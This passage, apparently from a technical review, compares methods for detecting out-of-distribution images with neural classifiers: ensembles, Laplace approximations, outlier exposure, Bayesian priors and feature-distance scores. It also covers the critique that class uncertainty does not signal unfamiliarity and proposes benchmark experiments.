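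Ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single networks on these tasks, even though their members started with the same pre-trained weights in all but the last layers. Last-layer Laplace was the best calibrated single-network method on the animal photographs, but it was significantly less accurate than the other methods on the satellite and cell images. Drawing more samples barely helped, so Seligmann and colleagues attribute this to the approximation itself. Laplace approximations therefore don't always preserve the trained network's accuracy when there are many classes.

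Seligmann and colleagues found no benefit from ensembles when they fine-tuned language models to classify text. They suspect the ensemble members started so close together that they all reached the same peak of the posterior. Large pre-trained image networks could have the same problem, although the image tasks here showed no sign of it.

### Stronger networks

Pre-training can improve detection more than any of the five approaches does. Mukhoti and colleagues cite an AUROC of about 96% for a Vision Transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) that was pre-trained on other images, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The pre-training images may have included CIFAR-10's classes, in which case the OOD images were not entirely new to the network.

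The architecture alone doesn't seem to be responsible. On the full ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage in OOD detection for transformers trained only on ImageNet, even though these transformers classified about 81% of images correctly and the ResNet-50 76%. They then kept the architecture fixed and changed the pre-training. DINOv2, which learns image features without labels, did better than the ordinary transformer on every OOD test with a linear classifier trained on its features. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, clearly improved far-OOD detection but gave mixed results on near-OOD sets.

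When a linear classifier is trained on fixed features, a last-layer Laplace approximation covers every weight trained for the task. Members of an ensemble of these classifiers would share all their features and could differ only in the last layer. The ranking from small-image benchmarks may therefore not hold for this increasingly common design.

### What a five-way comparison would need

ImageNet-200 is a practical benchmark for running all five approaches. Fifteen ordinary ResNet-18 networks, trained from different random starts, would provide fifteen MAP networks and three separate ensembles of five. Both forms of Laplace approximation could also be fitted to each network. The all-layer form would need the most computation at prediction time. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a linearised prediction for 200 classes involves roughly 2.2 billion derivatives per image.

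Outlier exposure would need its own training runs, with at least two sets of outliers: the other 800 ImageNet classes, and photographs from a source not used for the familiar or test images. Comparing the two would show how much detection depends on a shared source. All five approaches should get the same validation images and the same choice of scores, including energy, with temperature scaling as a control.

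The OOD images should include images from NINCO, from a cleaned version of SSB-hard with several thousand images, and from ImageNet classes that appear in neither the training set nor the outlier set. Corrupted images of training classes should be tested separately, so that rejecting a foggy photo of a dog doesn't count as a correct OOD detection.

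## Does uncertainty about the class show that an image is unfamiliar?

All five approaches produce class probabilities, and the usual detector flags an image as out-of-distribution when its largest class probability is low. A low value indicates uncertainty about which known class applies, which is different from whether the image comes from the same source as the training data. The detector can therefore flag familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones. For example, it flags an ordinary MNIST image of a 4 that could equally be a 9, because each class gets about 50%. A picture of a walking stick may get 99% for "1", in which case the detector accepts it.

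Critics turned this into a general objection, first against Bayesian networks in 2021 and then against the whole family of methods in 2025.

### The argument step by step

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argue that small improvements can't repair detectors built on an ordinary classifier. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its training classes.
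2. A new object can share those features with one class and differ in features the classifier never learned, so the classifier may be confident about it.
3. Familiar images can be ambiguous, so the classifier may be unsure about them.
4. Doubt about the class is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to be OOD.
5. Bayesian averaging, ensembles and training outliers leave this mismatch in place.

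For the first two steps, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD images. The network classified 95% of familiar images correctly. Training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%. Confidence depends on the same features, so it can't separate dogs from cats either.

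To test ambiguous images, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in which human annotators had found objects from several classes. Networks are much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. The AUROC for distinguishing them from OOD images of new classes was only about 60%.

The fifth step is the most disputable. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited training data the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the weights, so uncertainty about the weights disappears even though OOD images still exist. They fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from an ImageNet network. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching the MAP network's performance.

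This outcome isn't inevitable, because even unlimited data leaves uncertainty about any change in the weights that doesn't affect the output for familiar images. In the earlier fur-and-ears model, raising the data's curvature from 100 to 10,000 cuts the familiar image's variance from 0.010 to 0.0001. The variance for the image with fur and no ears stays at 0.5, because images with both features constrain only the sum of the two weights. But real features rarely occur together so consistently, and in Li and colleagues' experiment too little of this uncertainty remained to help.

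Outlier exposure also fits the fifth step imperfectly. Its ideal prediction depends on how likely the image is to be a task image rather than an outlier. That is close to the right question, but only for outliers like those in training. Li and colleagues gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra OOD class trained on cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but couldn't reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

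### The prior decides where a posterior is uncertain

The earlier critique, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), applies even to a perfectly computed posterior. Detection relies on plausible settings of the weights agreeing on familiar inputs and disagreeing elsewhere, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee the disagreement. Suppose a model contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and the data come from g. The posterior soon puts all its probability on g, and the model is then certain everywhere, including far from the data.

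Where disagreement survives depends on which functions the prior allowed in the first place. A Gaussian process shows this clearly, because it is a prior directly over functions and its posterior has an exact formula. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one noisy observation at x₁, with noise variance σ², the variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

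The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the part that the observation removes. With an observation at x₁ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, three common priors give:

| Input x | Smooth functions (RBF kernel) | Straight lines through the origin | Functions that repeat every 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 (observed) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.27 | 0.09 |

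All three calculations are correct Bayesian inference, but only the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), gives a variance that rises steadily with distance from the observation. With the straight-line prior, the variance is zero at the origin, where there are no data, because every line passes through that point. With the repeating prior, the variance is the same at 5 as at 1.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) explains that with many observations and an RBF kernel, the variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data's density. This is what a detector needs, at least when inputs have few dimensions. The density estimate probably gets much worse when they have many.

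A very wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's activation function. For ReLU networks, the prior variance changes from input to input, and the kernel doesn't act as a measure of distance. On two-dimensional toy data, the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network didn't reflect where the training data lay, while a network with cosine activations behaved like the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning also sampled the posteriors of ordinary-sized networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, and found the same patterns. Approximating the posterior more accurately than Laplace does would therefore not necessarily improve detection.

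The evidence on images is more limited. D'Angelo and Henning used an infinitely wide ReLU network trained on pairs of MNIST digits to compare the most uncertain familiar test digit with the least uncertain Fashion-MNIST picture. Uncertainty was much higher for the digit. Because this comparison uses only the extremes, it proves that the ranking contains errors but not that there are many. Henning and colleagues conclude only that anyone who uses Bayesian neural networks for out-of-distribution detection should justify doing so.

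### Replies from the Bayesian side

Henning and colleagues recommend scoring images by how much the ensemble's members disagree instead of by total uncertainty. This suits ambiguous images, because the members can all be unsure about a digit without disagreeing.

Even so, disagreement has often been worse than total entropy at detecting unfamiliar images. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues attribute this to curated benchmarks, where few familiar images are ambiguous. High total entropy then usually does mean that an image is unfamiliar, so removing the part caused by ambiguity gains little. They therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which adds generated digits with several plausible labels. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) uses the same data and argument to support disagreement, but acknowledges that mutual information is not the best score on curated sets. The upper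 limit on disagreement that Xia and Bouganis describe is probably another reason it detects less well.

Disagreement can't help with the walking stick if every member is confident that it is a "1".

Another reply is to choose a better prior. Some methods make a network's prior imitate a chosen Gaussian process, but D'Angelo and Henning point out that the user has to specify the region of inputs where the imitation should hold. Choosing that region resembles choosing training outliers. Good detection may also conflict with good prediction. On data with a known periodic pattern, a periodic prior had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF prior, but it was confident far outside the data because such a prior is meant to extrapolate the pattern.

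#### Small training sets

If weight uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, a Bayesian network should help most when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested that setting in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They used variational Bayes to train a LeNet on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST images, with a prior that mixes a narrow and a wide Gaussian. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 images and a ResNet-18 whose prior came from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. They compared these networks with an ordinary LeNet and an ordinarily fine-tuned ResNet-18. They averaged each Bayesian prediction over 500 draws of the weights.

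Besides entropy, they tried a neighbour score on the logits. It takes the distance to the k-th nearest training image, adds the distance to the nearest class, and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. A high score marks an image that is far from the training data or not clearly closer to one class. Averaged over four OOD sets, the AUROCs are:

| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, neighbours | Bayesian, entropy | Bayesian, neighbours |
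|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 46.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 73.3% | 87.0% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 79.4% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

With entropy as the score, the Bayesian network leads by 39 points at 500 MNIST images and by 16 at 5,000. This fits the expectation that the advantage shrinks with more data. But at 500 images the Bayesian network is also a much better classifier (92.6% accuracy against 84.2%), and the ordinary LeNet had no prior, so weight decay might have closed part of the gap. At 5,000 images the accuracies are nearly equal, so accuracy is less likely to explain the 16-point lead.

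Changing the score improves detection almost as much as changing the network. With 5,000 MNIST images, using the neighbour score raises the ordinary network's result from 79.4% to 94.0%, within two points of the Bayesian network's result with entropy. On CIFAR-10, where both networks start from pre-trained weights, the Bayesian network gains less than one point over the ordinary one with either score. Disagreement works poorly on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 68.7%, which Raina and Schmah attribute to the simple Gaussian prior.

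Bayesian methods can keep their advantage even when the training set is large. Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that they generally beat an ordinary network on standard image sets. But even the best models did worse when the familiar and OOD classes overlapped slightly.

### Scoring the features of a single network

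The neighbour score already hints at an alternative, which is to keep one network and measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score measures distance from the class means μ_k, scaled by the features' covariance Σ:

min_k (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k)

Suppose the features have two coordinates with unit variance, and the two class means are (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The logit that separates the classes is then six times the first coordinate. A familiar but ambiguous image at (0, 0) gets a confidence of 50%, while a new object at (3, 8) gets almost 100%, so ranking by confidence makes the ambiguous image look less familiar than the new object. The Mahalanobis score is 9 for the ambiguous image and 64 for the new object, so it correctly identifies the new object as the less familiar of the two.

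This only works if the network keeps the second coordinate. Training may discard that coordinate because it doesn't help separate the classes, and the network then maps the new object to (3, 0), which is a class mean. Researchers call this feature collapse, and it happened to the dogs among the cats.

#### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent collapse through the network's architecture. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, help preserve differences between images. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch those differences. Together, they are meant to keep distances between features within fixed multiples of the distances between images.

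After ordinary training, one pass through the training images gives the mean and covariance of each class's features, which define a mixture of Gaussians. A low density under this mixture marks an image as unfamiliar. For images with a high density, the entropy of the class probabilities indicates ambiguity.

These are their AUROCs for a WideResNet-28-10, averaged over 25 runs:

| Trained on | OOD images | One network, entropy | One network, feature density | Five networks, entropy |
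|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% |

A single network with a feature score matches the ensemble on most dataset pairs and beats it by eight points on one, with a fifth of the training. The ensemble is still slightly better at telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart, and it also classifies images more accurately.

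On Dirty-MNIST, a single network's entropy could not separate out-of-distribution images of clothes from ambiguous digits. Feature density separated them in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but not in a LeNet or a VGG-16, which have no residual connections. On ImageNet-O, density scored 71.3% with a ResNet-50, against 60.3% for the entropy of a three-network ensemble. This comparison favours density, because ImageNet-O's images were chosen to make confidence-based detection fail. With a VGG-16, the ensemble scored higher, at 58.7% against 54.3% for density.

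#### Distance has blind spots too

Li and colleagues make the same objection to feature scores, which measure whether an image's features are unusual. Selecting the most useful feature directions with knowledge of the OOD images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions that helped with one OOD set hurt on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

A more accurate density can even make detection worse. When Li and colleagues replaced the fitted covariances of ImageNet features step by step with an identity matrix, the model described familiar images less well but detected OOD images better. This can happen in one dimension when familiar images follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD images follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also rejects familiar images far below 0,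 where OOD images hardly occur. A wrong density centred far below 0 gives 92.1%, the best possible.

The ideal score is the density ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar), and its numerator depends on which OOD images the detector encounters. The "wrong question" objection therefore applies to every detector that makes no assumption about those images. The objection explains why no score is best for every set of OOD images, but it doesn't help a user choose among imperfect scores.

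#### Features from pre-training

Pre-training on many classes can give a model features that it would never learn from the task itself. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reported the 96% AUROC cited earlier for a pre-trained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The previous best was 85%. One example image from each OOD class raised the new score to 98.7%, so the features evidently already contained the information needed to separate the two sets.

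Larger models still don't fully separate familiar images from OOD ones. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image to set an upper limit for distance scores. With ImageNet as the familiar data and new ImageNet classes as OOD, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC even on features from the largest DINOv2 network, and the best practical score was clearly worse.

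*Fi-ImageNet-1k* directly tests confident mistakes, since all its OOD images had been mistaken for members of an ImageNet class. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that was labelled "electric ray". The lowest FPR95 across eight networks and 21 scores was 64.4%, from DINOv3, a 2025 network, with a Mahalanobis-type score. Scores of that type were best for six of the eight networks, but on DINOv3 the best score led the runner-up by only 2.8 points.

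### Training changes which score wins

How a network was trained affects the comparison between scores more than most papers on single methods suggest. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using eight OOD sets. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76.2%. Above that, detection declined slightly, but its rank correlation with accuracy was only −0.08, so accuracy in this range predicts almost nothing about detection.

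No score was best for every training recipe. Training methods that blend images, such as MixUp and CutMix, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits. Scores that rely on those logits or on particular activation patterns deteriorated most, while distance-based scores were comparatively stable. A feature score that beats confidence on one downloaded network may therefore do worse than confidence on another with the same architecture.

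Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the winner also depends on how different the OOD images are. They compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet:

| What the score must find | Convolutional network (VGG-13) | Fine-tuned Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
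| The network's own mistakes on familiar images | class probabilities | class probabilities |
| Near OOD images | energy, largest logit | no consistent winner |
| Far OOD images | distances to class means and boundaries | mostly feature reconstruction errors |

The top row supports the critics' distinction. Scores based on class probabilities are best at finding doubtful labels, but other scores are better at finding unfamiliar images. Scores based on features aren't always better, though, since the convolutional networks' best scores on near OOD images still come mainly from the logits.

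Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict the best scores from how tightly each class's training features cluster. A rule learned on VGG-13 networks worked well on ResNet-18s, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers it did about as well as a random shortlist.

Earlier layers can also provide useful features. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) averaged confidence scores from several layers of pre-trained networks, choosing the layers without using any OOD images. For one CLIP model with ImageNet as the familiar data, average FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, though FPR95 on one set of scenes rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Transformers trained on class labels barely benefited.

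### An experiment to separate better uncertainty from better features

Most comparisons change the network and the score together. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, for example, compares one network's feature density with five networks' entropy. The missing case is the average feature density of five networks. If using five networks improves density as much as it improves entropy, the gains from ensembling and from using density add up, and users can combine them. If it doesn't improve density at all, ensembling mainly made up for entropy being a poor score.

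The test set should have four groups of images: clear familiar images, ambiguous familiar images, new objects that resemble one class, and new objects that resemble none. Disagreement should help on the ambiguous images, and feature scores should help on the new objects that resemble one class. An average over all four groups would hide both effects.

A linear classifier trained on the features with the OOD labels, as in Li and colleagues' study, would show whether poor detection comes from the features or from the score. If the classifier fails along with the practical scores, the features don't separate the images linearly, and better pre-training is a more promising remedy than more ensemble members or a wider posterior. If only the practical scores fail, a better score might extract the information from the existing features.

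Repeating the experiment with training sets ranging from 500 images to the full collection would test the claim that Bayesian uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. The ordinary networks would need weight decay and early stopping, so that the Bayesian networks don't score better merely because they overfit less.
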